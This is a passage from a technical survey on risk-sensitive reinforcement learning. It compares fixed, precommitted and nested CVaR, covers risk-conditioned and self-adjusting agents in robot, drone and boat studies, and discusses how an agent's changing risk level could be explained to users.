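At β = −1 and β = −0.5, the agents chose each option some of the time over a wide range of payments. Within this range, their choices seemed to depend only on the gamble's average, not on the fixed payment. Delétang and colleagues have no clear explanation, but they suggest that a cautious agent treats its environment as an opponent, and the best strategy against an opponent is often partly random, as in rock-paper-scissors. Because the agent doesn't switch at a single payment in this range, a user who offered it only a few choices could get a misleading premium.

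The other surprise was that the agent with β = 0, the neutral setting, was slightly risk-averse. Delétang and colleagues think this came from the random actions that agents take during training to explore.

### When the setting makes little difference

In some tasks, a cautious agent and a neutral one behave almost identically. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2025) studies a task in which eight jobs arrive one at a time, each with a random value between 0 and 1. The agent must assign each job to one of eight workers, who have different skill levels and do exactly one job each. The reward is the job's value multiplied by the worker's skill. In an all-or-nothing version, a worker with a skill of 0.7 earns the full value with probability 0.7 and otherwise earns nothing.

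The neutral agent maximises the average reward. The cautious agent gives equal weight to the average and to the worse of two randomly drawn outcomes. Over 10,000 test episodes, the results were:

| Version | Policy | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value × skill | Neutral | 2.449 | 0.608 |
| Value × skill | Cautious | 2.432 | 0.585 |
| All-or-nothing | Neutral | 2.452 | 0.882 |
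| All-or-nothing | Cautious | 2.427 | 0.871 |

In the first version, caution lowered the average reward by 0.7% and the standard deviation by 3.8%. In the all-or-nothing version, it lowered the average by 1.0% and the standard deviation by 1.2%. Ruszczyński and Zhang explain that risk is difficult to control in this task because the agent cannot choose the jobs or the workers, only who does which job.

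The last two jobs show how similar the policies are. The agent sees the value of the current job and decides whether to use the better remaining worker now or save that worker for the final job. The final job is worth 0.5 on average, so the neutral agent uses the better worker now if the current job is worth more than 0.5. The worse of two random jobs is worth 1/3 on average, so the cautious agent values the final job at halfway between 1/2 and 1/3, or about 0.417. The two agents choose differently only when the current job is worth between 0.417 and 0.5, which happens one time in twelve. A user who compared only average rewards would need about 10,000 episodes from each agent to tell them apart reliably.

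Ruszczyński and Zhang found a similar result when an agent had to divide a fixed amount of capital among five risky options over eight rounds. The cautious agent's reward was 0.4% lower on average, and its standard deviation was 2.8% lower. Once an agent has found the best option, it can reduce its risk only by spreading its capital over worse ones. In a four-round version, the cautious agent sometimes also had the higher average reward, much like the cautious Atari agents. Ruszczyński and Zhang suspect that caution compensated for a crude model of the task.

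### When caution does not prevent the worst outcomes

Some agents become so cautious that they barely do their task, and still have very bad episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, studied tasks with a safety cost separate from the reward and a cost budget of 25 per episode. CVaR here is the average cost of the 10% of episodes with the highest cost. An agent is "tail-safe" if its CVaR is within the budget.

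Tetteh and Fleming used two kinds of simulated task. In the locomotion tasks, a body has to move without breaking a speed limit. In the navigation tasks, a robot has to avoid hazards while it reaches goals, presses buttons or does similar things. Their method, which penalises actions with a high predicted tail cost, was tail-safe in every training run on three of the four locomotion tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth. It was not tail-safe on any of the four navigation tasks, and neither were the two standard methods they compared it with.

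Stricter constraints did not bring the CVaR within budget. Tetteh and Fleming tried four types on a navigation task called PointGoal1. As the penalties increased, the return fell towards zero, but the CVaR stayed above about 130, more than five times the budget. One standard algorithm would have passed an ordinary safety check on this task, with an average cost of 19. But its CVaR was 139, and its return was only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best algorithms. A user might easily mistake such an agent for a cautious one because it does so little.

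The tasks differ in how often an agent can be both safe and successful. On two of the locomotion tasks, at least 99.5% of test episodes stayed within the budget, and these safe episodes typically had high returns. On one navigation task, the safe episodes had returns near zero. On another, only 7% of episodes were both safe and successful. One likely reason is that an agent can obey a speed limit in a locomotion task by slowing down, whereas the hazards in a navigation task may lie on the way to the goal. Tetteh and Fleming did not isolate the cause, and the two kinds of task differ in other ways too.

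They also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run for each number. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the CVaR rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With two hazards, 94% of episodes were within the budget, but the return was about zero and the CVaR was 116. The other 6% were bad enough to put the CVaR far over the budget. So before making an agent more cautious, a designer should count the test episodes that are both safe and successful. If there are very few, a stricter setting may only reduce the return.

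### Signs that a user could watch for

These experiments suggest four signs of caution: taking detours, waiting, refusing to start and quitting early. None of the studies tested whether people can recognise an agent's risk attitude from these signs, each of which can have other causes.

The clearest sign of caution is a detour that avoids only uncertainty. In Luo and Delage's balancing task, the agent earned 1 point per step, plus random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 when it was on one side of the track. A risk-neutral agent has no reason to avoid that side, so the share of time an agent spends on the other side is a good measure of its caution.

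Most detours are harder to interpret because the danger they avoid also lowers the average return of the short route. If accidents on the short route are common enough, even a risk-neutral delivery robot takes the long one. A user who does not know the accident rate cannot tell whether the robot is cautious or the short route is dangerous enough to make any robot avoid it.

A risky route is just as ambiguous, because a robot may choose it to learn something. *When Information is Worth the Risk* (2026) analyses a robot that weighs the information it expects to gain on a path against the risk it perceives there. If the weight on risk is below a certain threshold, the robot chooses the more dangerous but more informative path. The reward may also penalize accidents too little. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Knox and colleagues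 of published reward functions for self-driving cars. Even under the most risk-averse of these, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US would be acceptable. A risk-neutral agent trained on such a reward could drive recklessly.

Waiting and quitting both appeared in a grid experiment by Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026), in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*. The agent lost 1 point per step, gained 35 for reaching the goal and lost 35 for hitting an obstacle. The episode ended when it reached the goal, hit an obstacle or had taken 35 steps. The agent moved at random in 8% of steps.

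An almost risk-neutral agent took the shortest path, through a narrow corridor, and reached the goal on its fourth step if no random move interfered. Moderately cautious agents took the same risky corridor but made two unnecessary moves near the goal, so they arrived on the sixth step with 30 points instead of 32. They delayed because the training objective penalised uncertainty in the reward at each step, not in the total. The chance of making four moves without a random one was only about 72%, so the reward on the fourth step was quite uncertain. Arrival on the sixth step was much more certain. If the objective had depended only on the total return, the agents would have gained nothing from this delay.

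The most cautious agents headed straight for an obstacle because hitting one at once made the loss more predictable. Staying away from the obstacles for all 35 steps would also cost 35 points, and a random move could still make the result worse. Extreme caution can therefore look self-destructive, but a neutral agent will also quit if continuing costs more than the goal is worth.

A cautious agent may also refuse to start. Suppose the delivery robot can only take the short route or stay at the depot for a return of 0. The short route's CVaR is 10 − 2/α, which is negative when α is below 0.2. A robot with a lower α would never make a delivery, even though a trip returns 8 on average. But the robot might also stay at the depot because its training failed, like the maze agents that never learned to reach their target.

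Caution is hard to separate from pessimism about the danger, as a study of mice shows. Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, modelled 26 mice that had found a new object in a familiar space. All the mice were cautious at first, approaching with their tails behind them. Seventeen later became more confident, but the nine most timid kept making short visits and then retreating. In the model, short visits give little evidence that the object is safe, so the fear lasts. The mice wait between visits partly because their curiosity needs time to recover, so the waiting is not purely a sign of caution.

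The model gave each mouse a CVaR risk level, α, and a set of initial beliefs about the danger. Shen and Dayan could not determine the two separately, because a mouse with a low α and optimistic beliefs behaved much like one with a higher α and more pessimistic beliefs. A model in which every mouse was risk-neutral and only their beliefs differed fitted the behaviour equally well. However, a model in which all the mice had the same beliefs and only α differed could not reproduce the full range of behaviour.

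## Why can one CVaR level produce different behaviour?

The designer of a software agent knows its risk level and may know the true odds, but these alone do not determine what the agent will do. "CVaR at 10%" is a complete instruction for a single gamble, but an agent that makes several choices in a row faces a new return distribution after each one. The designer must therefore also decide when the agent assesses its risk.

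Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, distinguish three forms of CVaR:

- **Fixed CVaR** applies the same α afresh at every step, to all the returns that may still follow.
- **Precommitted CVaR** applies α once, to the return of the whole episode as seen from the start. Many papers call it static CVaR.
- **Nested CVaR** applies α at every step to the CVaR values of the situations that may come next. It is also known as dynamic CVaR.

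### A plan that the agent abandons

Gagne and Dayan compare the three forms in a small problem with α = 0.1. In the first state, the agent can go left and lose 4 for certain, or go right. Going right gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.9 and leads to a second state with probability 0.1. In the second state, going right gives 0 for certain, while going left gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

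From the start, the plan "right, then left" returns −2 with probability 0.01, 1 with probability 0.09 and 2 with probability 0.9. The worst tenth of outcomes are exactly those that pass through the second state, so the CVaR is (0.01 × (−2) + 0.09 × 1) / 0.1 = 0.7. The plan "right, then right" returns 0 throughout its worst tenth, so its CVaR is 0 and the agent should prefer "right, then left".

Suppose the agent reaches the second state. With fixed CVaR, it applies α = 0.1 to the outcomes that are still possible. The worst tenth of outcomes for left is the loss of 2, so left has a CVaR of −2, while right has a CVaR of 0. The agent abandons its plan and goes right, although the plan allowed for everything that has happened so far. Gagne and Dayan call this time inconsistency because the agent does not carry out the later choices that its earlier choice assumed.

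Changing course lowers the CVaR from 0.7 to 0 and the average return from 1.87 to 1.8. The only gain is that the worst return rises from −2 to 0. Judged from the start, "right, then right" is the better plan only when α is below 0.03. An observer who assumed the agent had planned both choices from the start would therefore think it much more cautious than its α of 0.1 implies.

A precommitted agent keeps to its plan by adjusting α during the episode. Everything that can happen in the second state belongs to the worst tenth of the episode's outcomes, so the correct α there is 1.0, at which CVaR is the plain average. Going left averages 0.7 and going right gives 0, so the agent goes left as planned. If the agent wins 2 instead, none of its outcomes belongs to the worst tenth, and α is 0. Weighted by their probabilities, the two values average 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, which is α at the start.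 At every step of any episode, the weighted average of the possible next values of α equals the current one, so if α rises after bad luck, it must fall after good luck.

Nested CVaR is also time-consistent, but it leads to the other plan. The agent works backwards, finds that right is better in the second state, and values the first choice on that basis. It plans "right, then right" and follows that plan.

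### How a remote loss travels back to the start

Gagne and Dayan then add a very unlikely disaster. Either action in the second state now has a 10% chance of leading to a third state, which has a 10% chance of leading to a fourth, which has a 10% chance of giving a loss of 5. Otherwise the third and fourth states give a reward of 0. An agent that goes right in the first state therefore has a one in 10,000 chance of losing 5. This lowers the whole-episode CVaR of "right, then right" only slightly, from 0 to −0.005.

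With nested CVaR, the fourth state is worth −5 because the worst tenth of its outcomes is the loss of 5. The third state is also worth −5, because the worst tenth of its outcomes is arrival in the fourth. By the same reasoning, the second state is worth −5, and so is going right at the start. Going left brings a certain loss of only 4, so the agent goes left. It gives up an average return of about 1.8 to avoid a loss that is only slightly larger and almost never happens.

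The nested agent considers only the worst tenth of the remaining outcomes at each step, which leaves 0.01% of outcomes after four steps. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes nested CVaR at α = 0.5 as the expected value if the worst half of transitions occurs at every step. The probability of this happening ten steps in a row is about one in 1,000.

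The number of steps can therefore matter as much as α. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) studies a series of stages that each give a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. At α = 0.1, a single stage is worth −1 under all three forms of CVaR. Ten stages are worth −10 under nested CVaR, as if the agent were sure to lose every time. The whole-episode CVaR of the same ten stages is about 4.3, because gains in the other stages nearly always outweigh a loss in one.

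A nested agent is sometimes far less pessimistic than a precommitted one. In another example from the same paper, a reward of 1 lies at the end of a series of steps, each with a 5% chance of ending the episode with nothing. At α = 0.1, this 5% fills half of the tail, so a nested agent halves the value at each step. Two steps from the reward, it values its position at 0.25. The chance of failing within two steps is 9.75%, which fills almost the whole tail, so the whole-episode CVaR, which the precommitted agent uses, is only 0.025.

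### Three agents beside a lava pit

The contrast is easiest to see in a gridworld from Gagne and Dayan. The agent starts in the top left corner and can move left or right. It reaches the goal by leaving the grid on the right, which earns a reward of 3, and quits by leaving on the left, which carries a penalty of 2. Any move may slip downwards, and falling off the bottom row into lava carries a penalty of 15. Moves to the right slip twice as often as moves to the left, so heading for the goal is riskier than quitting.

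At α = 0.18, the three forms produce three different agents:

- The precommitted agent heads for the goal from every square, even right beside the lava.
- The fixed agent sets out for the goal, but turns round and tries to quit if it slips to a lower row.
- The nested agent quits at once.

A precommitted agent with α = 0.18 would turn left and quit if it began its episode in the bottom row, but it goes right if it has slipped there from the top row. The square, the dangers and the setting are identical, so the difference comes from the agent's history. For the agent that slipped, the bottom row is part of the bad tail it accepted at the start, so its CVaR level has risen and it gives more weight to the chance of still reaching the goal.

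At clearly higher or lower settings, the agents behave more alike, either all pursuing the goal or all quitting. They coincide at α = 1, where each maximises the average, and in the limit as α approaches 0, where each considers only the worst case. The form of CVaR matters at the settings in between, which are the reason a designer would choose CVaR.

These results all come from calculation and simulation. Gagne and Dayan also fitted their model to the choices of 792 people, but the task was too simple to distinguish the three forms, so we cannot tell from it which form human caution resembles.

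### Why past rewards change the best action

The delivery robot can show why a precommitted agent needs to know its history. Suppose it makes two deliveries a day and an episode is one day. Only the short route (10, or −30 with a 5% chance of an accident) reaches the first customer. For the second, the robot can choose the short route again or the long one (always 6). An accident does not stop it from driving. There are four possible plans:

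| After a delivery | After an accident | Average return | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| long | long | 14.0 | −4 |
| long | short | 14.1 | −3 |
| short | long | 15.9 | −21 |
| short | short | 16.0 | −20 |

The best plan for a whole-day CVaR at 10% is to take the long route if the first trip went well and the short route if it ended in an accident. If the robot ignored the first result, its best plan would be to always take the long route, which gives a CVaR of −4. Fixed CVaR at the same α leads to always taking the long route, because that route is better for a single trip at this level.

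The CVaR formula penalises any shortfall from a target, η, and the best target here is 16. After a successful first trip, the robot has 10 and needs 6 more. The long route provides exactly 6, while the short route risks a large shortfall, and exceeding the target brings no benefit. After an accident, the robot has −30 and needs 46. No route can provide that much, so every unit of reward reduces the shortfall by one unit. The short route is then the best choice because it has the highest average reward.

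To act this way, the robot needs to remember only how much of the target is still missing, not its whole history. Bäuerle and Ott proved in 2011 that adding this one number to the agent's description of its situation is enough, as Muni and colleagues recount. The number, called the threshold here, starts at η, and after each step the agent subtracts the reward it has received. With discounting, it also divides the result by the discount factor. A policy that depends only on the current situation and threshold can then be optimal. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) applies the same subtraction to an agent that must infer its rewards from comparisons between episodes.

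### Making the threshold learnable

A practical weakness of the 2011 method is that it sets every reward in the enlarged problem to zero until the end of the episode, when the agent is penalised for its shortfall. If an episode has no fixed end, the agent never receives this feedback. Muni and colleagues also prove that an ordinary learner with bounded value estimates would settle on a value of zero for every situation and learn nothing.

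Their solution, from February 2026, credits each step with the reduction in the shortfall. The credits add up to the starting shortfall minus the final one, so the goal is the same. The robot's first delivery cuts the shortfall from 16 to 6, earning a credit of 10. A second delivery by the short route also has a reward of 10, but its credit is only 6 because that is enough to reach the target. An accident on that trip gets the full −30. After an accident on the first trip, all later rewards count in full.

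The algorithm learns the values for all thresholds together and picks the best starting threshold for the chosen α. For the robot at α = 0.1, the expected shortfall below a threshold of 16 is 0.05 × 38 = 1.9, which gives 16 − 1.9/0.1 = −3, as in the table.

Muni and colleagues tested this on a grid where the penalty was 1 for each step and 10 for entering a crater. A single training run covered risk levels (α) from 0.01 to 1. As α fell, the agent entered fewer craters, and between 0.6 and 0.5 it switched from a short corridor to a longer, safer route. The version that learned by trial and error closely matched exact planning, except near this switch, where its results varied more.

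These problems were small enough for their values to be stored in a table, and the thresholds had to be rounded to a grid. The guarantee weakens as the agent becomes more cautious. With a discount factor of 0.9 and α = 0.1, the CVaR achieved could fall short of the best possible by up to 90 times the grid spacing. Muni and colleagues leave larger problems, which would need neural networks, to future work.

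### A tempting shortcut that fails

Another approach adds the running level to the agent's situation instead of the running threshold. The level always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easier to divide into a grid than a sum of rewards. Chow and colleagues proposed this in 2015, and many later algorithms adopted it. In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Hau, Delage and colleagues proved that this approach can miss the best policy no matter how fine the grid is.

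The shortcut can give a higher CVaR than any real policy achieves because it assumes the wrong order of moves. The CVaR of a fixed policy equals the result of a game against an imaginary opponent. The opponent makes the result as bad as possible by raising the level in some of the possible next situations and lowering it in others, while keeping the average unchanged. The agent must commit to its policy first, but the shortcut chooses the best action for each level that the opponent might assign, as if the agent could see the opponent's move before making its own.

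Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, show that the fault is not only in the algorithm. They construct a problem in which no single policy based on the running level is best for every starting level. The threshold method avoids this difficulty because each starting level can have its own starting threshold.

Gagne and Dayan computed their precommitted agent for the lava grid with the 2015 method, before anyone had found the error in it. Hau and colleagues confirm that the running level still gives the correct CVaR for a policy fixed in advance, so it can be used to show that always heading for the goal is better, judged from the start, than giving up after a slip. It is less certain that always heading for the goal is the best possible policy at α = 0.18.

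### Which form does a trained agent use?

The training method usually determines the form of CVaR, even if the designer hasn't thought about it. Dabney and colleagues' distributional agent applies the same α every time it acts, which is fixed CVaR. Policy gradient methods that learn from the worst episodes are meant to optimise precommitted CVaR. But Muni and colleagues point out that most of these methods train a policy that depends only on the current situation, and the example of the robot's two deliveries shows what such a policy can miss. Patel and Ruszczyński trained their underwater robot by accumulating risk move by move, as nested CVaR does, but with a different risk measure.

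How much this matters in practice varies. In *Beyond CVaR*, Moghimi and Ku (2025) trained agents to trade an asset whose price tends to return to its average. At α = 0.5, two agents trained on whole-episode CVaR reached a CVaR of 0.27 and 0.28, while an agent trained with fixed CVaR reached only 0.14. At α = 0.2, the fixed agent's CVaR was slightly better than the other two (−0.17, compared with −0.21 and −0.27), but its average return was lower (0.40, compared with 0.56 and 0.64).

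### What a truthful explanation has to include

If the robot has an accident in the morning, it takes the same dangerous route in the afternoon, but after a safe morning it takes the long way round. To its owner, it looks reckless in the first case and timid in the second, although it follows its setting of 10% exactly in both. An explanation that gave only this setting would be true, but the owner would probably conclude that the robot was faulty.

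The missing information is the form of CVaR and the level that currently applies. Moghimi and Ku show how to calculate this level from a learned return distribution. In the simplest case, it is the probability, given the rewards so far, that the episode's total return will fall below the original threshold. The calculation must be corrected if the return has a nonzero probability of equalling the threshold exactly. For the robot, the level is 1 after an accident and about 0.053 after a delivery. An explanation could therefore read: "The setting is the worst 10% of whole days. After this morning's accident, today is already one of those days, so the robot is now choosing the route with the best average."

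Moghimi and Ku use the running level only to explain a finished policy, so the error that Hau and colleagues found does not affect their work. They followed one trading episode with α set to 0.5 and a threshold of 0.874. An early gain of about 0.40 lowered the level to 0.17. The level later rose to 0.82, then fell to 0 at the end, when the agent had collected 0.96, which was above the threshold.

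These levels depend on what the agent can still expect as well as on what it has received, so a user could not have guessed them from the running total of rewards. The total was lowest at the third step, at −0.97, yet the level was only 0.08. The agent had spent its money on an asset whose price had risen, and its next sale brought in 2.09.

The shift towards caution after good luck may be just as confusing. Gagne and Dayan simulated a second lava grid, in which the precommitted agent passed fairly close to the lava at first and kept further away once it had survived the first stretch. They call this an inverted "house money" effect, because gamblers tend to do the opposite and bet more freely with money they have just won. None of these studies tested whether users can follow a risk level that changes during an episode, or whether seeing it would change how much they trust the agent.

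Even a user who understands the robot's afternoon choice may object to it. Whole-day CVaR suits an owner who adds up the day's results and bears all the losses. But the earlier accident doesn't make the short route any safer for pedestrians, who would prefer a robot that assessed each trip afresh. The designer could build such a robot by making each delivery a separate episode. The level would then return to 0.1 after the accident, and the robot would take the long route. Anyone explaining the robot's choice therefore also has to say where an episode begins.

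## Can the risk level be changed after training?

The owner of a delivery robot may want it to be more careful on an icy day than on a dry one. If the designer trained the robot at a single risk level, changing that level could mean retraining it. A distributional agent may not need retraining, because it can average over a smaller part of the returns it already predicts. But if the agent was risk-neutral in training, those predictions are still based on risk-neutral choices later on.

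The usual solution is a risk-conditioned policy, which takes the risk level as an input:

1. At the start of each training episode, the algorithm draws a risk level at random, for example any α between 0 and 1 with equal probability.
2. The policy network receives this level along with the sensor readings.
3. The algorithm judges the agent's actions by the risk measure at that level and updates the network.
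4. After training, a user or another program sets the level.

One network then holds a range of policies, and a new risk setting takes effect at the next action. Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, used this technique for a mobile robot that navigates offices. They wanted to protect users from rare but serious outcomes, which most agents ignore even when guarding against them would reduce performance only slightly. Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, object that the agent needs far more training because it has to practise at every risk level. They did not compare their own method directly with the earlier one because the code for the earlier one was not public.

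### What the control does to a robot

Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, gave a four-legged robot called ANYmal a single risk parameter that an operator can change while the robot walks. They imagined an amateur driving the robot in a cautious mode and switching to a bolder one when it needs its full abilities. The parameter is the shift in the Wang measure, up to 1.5 in either direction. On the delivery robot's short route, a shift of 1.5 toward caution would raise the weight of an accident from 5% to 44%, and the same shift toward boldness would lower it to less than 0.1%.

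On a simulated obstacle course, the cautious robot walked slowly and got down a steep staircase on every attempt, while the bold one usually fell. The cautious robot refused to climb a 55 cm barrier, which the bold one got over in most cases. Schneider and colleagues then ordered the real robot to walk up two steps at 1.2 metres per second. (Their text gives eight tries per setting on the high step and seven on the low one, but their percentages fit only the reverse.)

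| Setting | 27 cm step: refused / failed / climbed | 41 cm step: refused / failed / climbed |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 / 4 / 2 | 6 / 1 / 0 |
| Neutral | 1 / 6 / 1 | 0 / 7 / 0 |
| Bold | 0 / 3 / 5 | 0 / 7 / 0 |

On the high step, no attempt succeeded at any setting, so refusing was sensible. On the low step, the robot failed four times at the cautious setting and three times at the bold one, perhaps because a tentative attempt is more dangerous than a forceful one. With eight tries per setting, this difference could be luck, but an operator can't assume that the cautious setting always means fewer failures.

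Schneider and colleagues also tried a control without a risk measure, in which they varied how much reward the robot received for following the speed command. At the most cautious setting, this reward was zero, and the robot learned to stand still.

A drone experiment shows the trade-off at more levels. Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2022), in *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, trained a 27.5-gram drone to fly to a goal between obstacles that it could detect only with four laser beams. They drew a new α for each training episode, though their network does not take α as an input. The level only determines which part of the predicted distribution the drone averages over. These are the results from 100 simulated environments with 12 obstacles:

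| Risk level | Reached goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average flight time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 59% | 17% | 24% | 18.5 s |
| α = 0.25 | 67% | 25% | 8% | 13.2 s |
| α = 0.5 | 66% | 28% | 6% | 9.5 s |
| α = 0.75 | 62% | 31% | 7% | 8.6 s |
| α = 1 | 57% | 41% | 2% | 8.1 s |
| Self-adjusting | 70% | 15% | 15% | 11.8 s |

Here the control works as a user would expect, with fewer collisions and longer flights at each more cautious setting. But the most cautious drone reached its goal about as often as the neutral one, because an increase in flights that ran out of time mostly offset the drop in collisions.

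### Agents that set their own level

The drone in the last row of the table adjusts α during the flight. At each step, it measures the spread of the lower half of its predicted returns around the median. It lowers α if the spread has grown since the previous step and raises α if the spread has shrunk, keeping α between 0.1 and 1. On one simulated flight, the drone was neutral for two seconds, cautious for about six seconds while it passed through the uncertain middle of the area, and then neutral again until it reached the goal.

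Liu and colleagues also flew real drones around artificial trees, boards and cylinders. The self-adjusting drone and the one fixed at a cautious α = 0.1 both completed all 15 flights, while the neutral drone crashed in five of its 15. The self-adjusting drone's clearest advantage over the cautious one was speed. In the most complex layout, it averaged 18.0 seconds and the cautious drone averaged 21.5. Neither kind of drone could get out of a U-shaped obstacle.

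Schubert and colleagues use novelty as the signal instead. Their method, Automatic Risk Adaptation (ARA), has two extra neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's output in the situations that the agent meets. Its error is small in familiar situations and large in new ones. ARA divides the error by its running average to get u, then sets

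α = e⁻ᵘ.

An average error gives α ≈ 0.37, a tenth of the average gives 0.90, and three times the average gives 0.05.

ARA's main result comes from one simulated task in which a two-legged robot walks over obstacles. ARA eventually fell about a seventh as often as agents with fixed CVaR levels and a quarter as often as the neutral agent. Its return was no higher than theirs, and two of the fixed-level agents had a better one. Each fall deducts 100 points, so falling much less should have raised ARA's return unless it also walked less far, which it probably did.

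The argument that users cannot choose a good risk level themselves is weaker. Schubert and colleagues trained an agent to get past lava in a light wind, then tested fixed levels in steps of 0.1 under other winds. The best level was 0.5 in a stronger wind from the same direction, and 0.1 and 0.9 in winds from two new directions. But they ran only 100 episodes per level. In the most dangerous wind, failure rates ranged from 34% to 49%. Chance alone would produce about that wide a range among ten equally good levels, so the changes in the best level may be noise.

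ARA can also get stuck at a cautious risk level. This happened in some runs of a four-legged walking task with constant friction and weight, where the agent explored little and performed much worse than in other runs. The timid mice in Shen and Dayan's model had a similar problem because they learned too little about the new object to stop fearing it.

Other controllers use simpler signals. *Robust Unmanned Surface Vehicle Navigation with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, McConnell and Englot, 2023) simulates a boat that sets α to its distance from the nearest obstacle divided by 10 metres, or to 1 if no obstacle is within 10 metres. In the harder of two test settings, this boat reached its goal in 81% of runs, while a risk-neutral boat did so in 76%. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (Shi, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a walking robot switch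 from a risk-neutral policy to one trained at α = 0.5 when the gap between the 25% and 75% quantiles of its predicted returns widens.

Such a signal can miss a rare accident. On the delivery robot's short route, both of these quantiles are 10, so the gap is zero despite the 5% chance of an accident. The drone's signal uses quantiles further into the tail, but with 16 levels the lowest is 6.25%, so it would also miss the accident if the predictions were exact. Both controllers may therefore stay risk-neutral when facing a rare disaster, the case for which people most want caution.

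Using reward to choose the risk level is even riskier. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Zeng and Dixit, 2025) trained separate walking policies to maximise average return while keeping the CVaR above a limit. On a real robot, a selection algorithm tried a neutral policy and two cautious ones, with α = 0.25 and α = 0.05, and settled on whichever earned the most reward. Within about two minutes, it chose the neutral policy on flat ground and the α = 0.25 policy on a ramp, where that policy also had the highest success rate.

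On grass with hidden soft cones, the most cautious policy succeeded in 85% of trials, compared with 60% at α = 0.25 and 55% for the neutral policy. But it earned slightly less reward per second, so the algorithm dropped it and split its choices between the other two. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that their method does not favour safer policies that earn less reward. A user who saw the robot stop using the most cautious policy might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the ground was safe.

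### Replacing the level with a set of weightings

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, make three objections to controlling risk with a single CVaR level. First, CVaR ignores all outcomes above the chosen tail. Second, agents train with one level per episode, or only at the neutral level, but must then act under a level that changes from step to step. Third, an agent that adjusts its own level needs a hand-made rule to turn a signal into a level, and its sensors may not detect the danger at all.

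Their agent instead gives a separate weight to each quantile of the return distribution. Early in training, it draws random weights for each decision, and these become more and more even as training continues. After training, it considers every set of weights within a certain distance, ρ, of equal weighting. It scores each action by the set that makes that action look worst, then picks the action with the best score. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The worst weights have a simple form:

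weight of return z ∝ e^(−λz),

where the algorithm chooses λ so that the weights lie exactly at distance ρ. Every outcome keeps some weight, but bad ones get more.

This still leaves one number, ρ, to set. At ρ = 0.005, the value used for a simulated boat, the accident on the delivery robot's short route would count as if its probability were 7.3% instead of 5%. The route would be worth about 7.1, the same as under CVaR at α ≈ 0.68, and the robot would still take it. It would switch to the long route at ρ ≈ 0.021. So ρ can work much like α, as a control that runs from neutral to cautious. Zhang and colleagues chose its value using separate test scenarios and then kept it fixed.

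In the hardest simulated boat setting, the new method succeeded in 87% of runs, compared with 74% for the older network with the distance rule and 73% for that network at the neutral level. Most of the gain came from the new training, since the new network reached 83% at the neutral level, without worst-case weighting. In the simulated drone task, success rose from 70% with the older network at its best fixed level to 84%, but collisions did not clearly fall (7.0%, compared with 6.2%). The improvement came from fewer flights running out of time.

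### What each design leaves to explain

None of these papers tested a control or a display on users, so any advice on how to explain a risk setting is only a proposal. A fixed setting needs one good label, preferably one that describes behaviour. A label such as "Cautious: walks slowly and may refuse high steps" would prepare an operator to see ANYmal stand in front of a step and ignore the command to walk. But even the simplest label can go wrong. In Schneider and colleagues' formula, a positive parameter means caution, but their results table labels −1.5 as the cautious setting.

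A self-adjusting agent needs to show its current level and the reason for the latest change. For the boat, the reason could be "An obstacle is 2.5 metres away, so the level is 0.25", which is easy to check. For ARA, an accurate message would be "this situation is unfamiliar" rather than "this situation is dangerous", because a danger that the agent met often in training may not trigger any caution. For the walking robot on grass, the message would have to be "this setting has earned the most reward so far".

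The drone's reason is harder to put into words. It responds to the spread of its predictions, not to clutter. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review, describes the drone as aggressive in open space and conservative in clutter. That description is easy to understand and matches the test flights, but a user who relied on it would be puzzled if the drone slowed down in an empty room. Zhang and colleagues' agent has no current α to show, because the worst weights differ from one action to the next. It could instead show the extra weight it gave a particular bad outcome, such as 7.3% instead of 5%.

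### Do unfamiliar levels behave as labelled?

The boat experiments suggest that changing the risk level after training may not work as intended. Lin and colleagues trained their network only at the neutral level and then tested it at others. At the more cautious setting of α = 0.25, the boat often moved so far away from obstacles that it left the permitted area. This happened in 29% of the harder runs, compared with 3% at α = 1. The boat had fewer failures of other kinds, such as collisions (11%, compared with 21%), but overall success fell from 76% to 60%.

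Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of network at the neutral level for their own version of the task. At α = 1, it succeeded in 73% of the hardest runs, close to the earlier result. At α = 0.25, it succeeded in only 17%, compared with 60% before. The two simulations may differ in detail, but their similar results at α = 1 did not predict the gap at α = 0.25. The network from Zhang and colleagues' new training also did poorly at α = 0.25, failing in about 90% of runs at every difficulty.

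Drawing the level at random in training should help, but it does not prepare the agent equally well for every setting. If α is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, only one training episode in 20 has a level below 0.05, so the agent gets little practice at the most cautious settings. If the level stays constant throughout each episode, the agent also gets no practice at changing it midway, even if it has seen every level many times.

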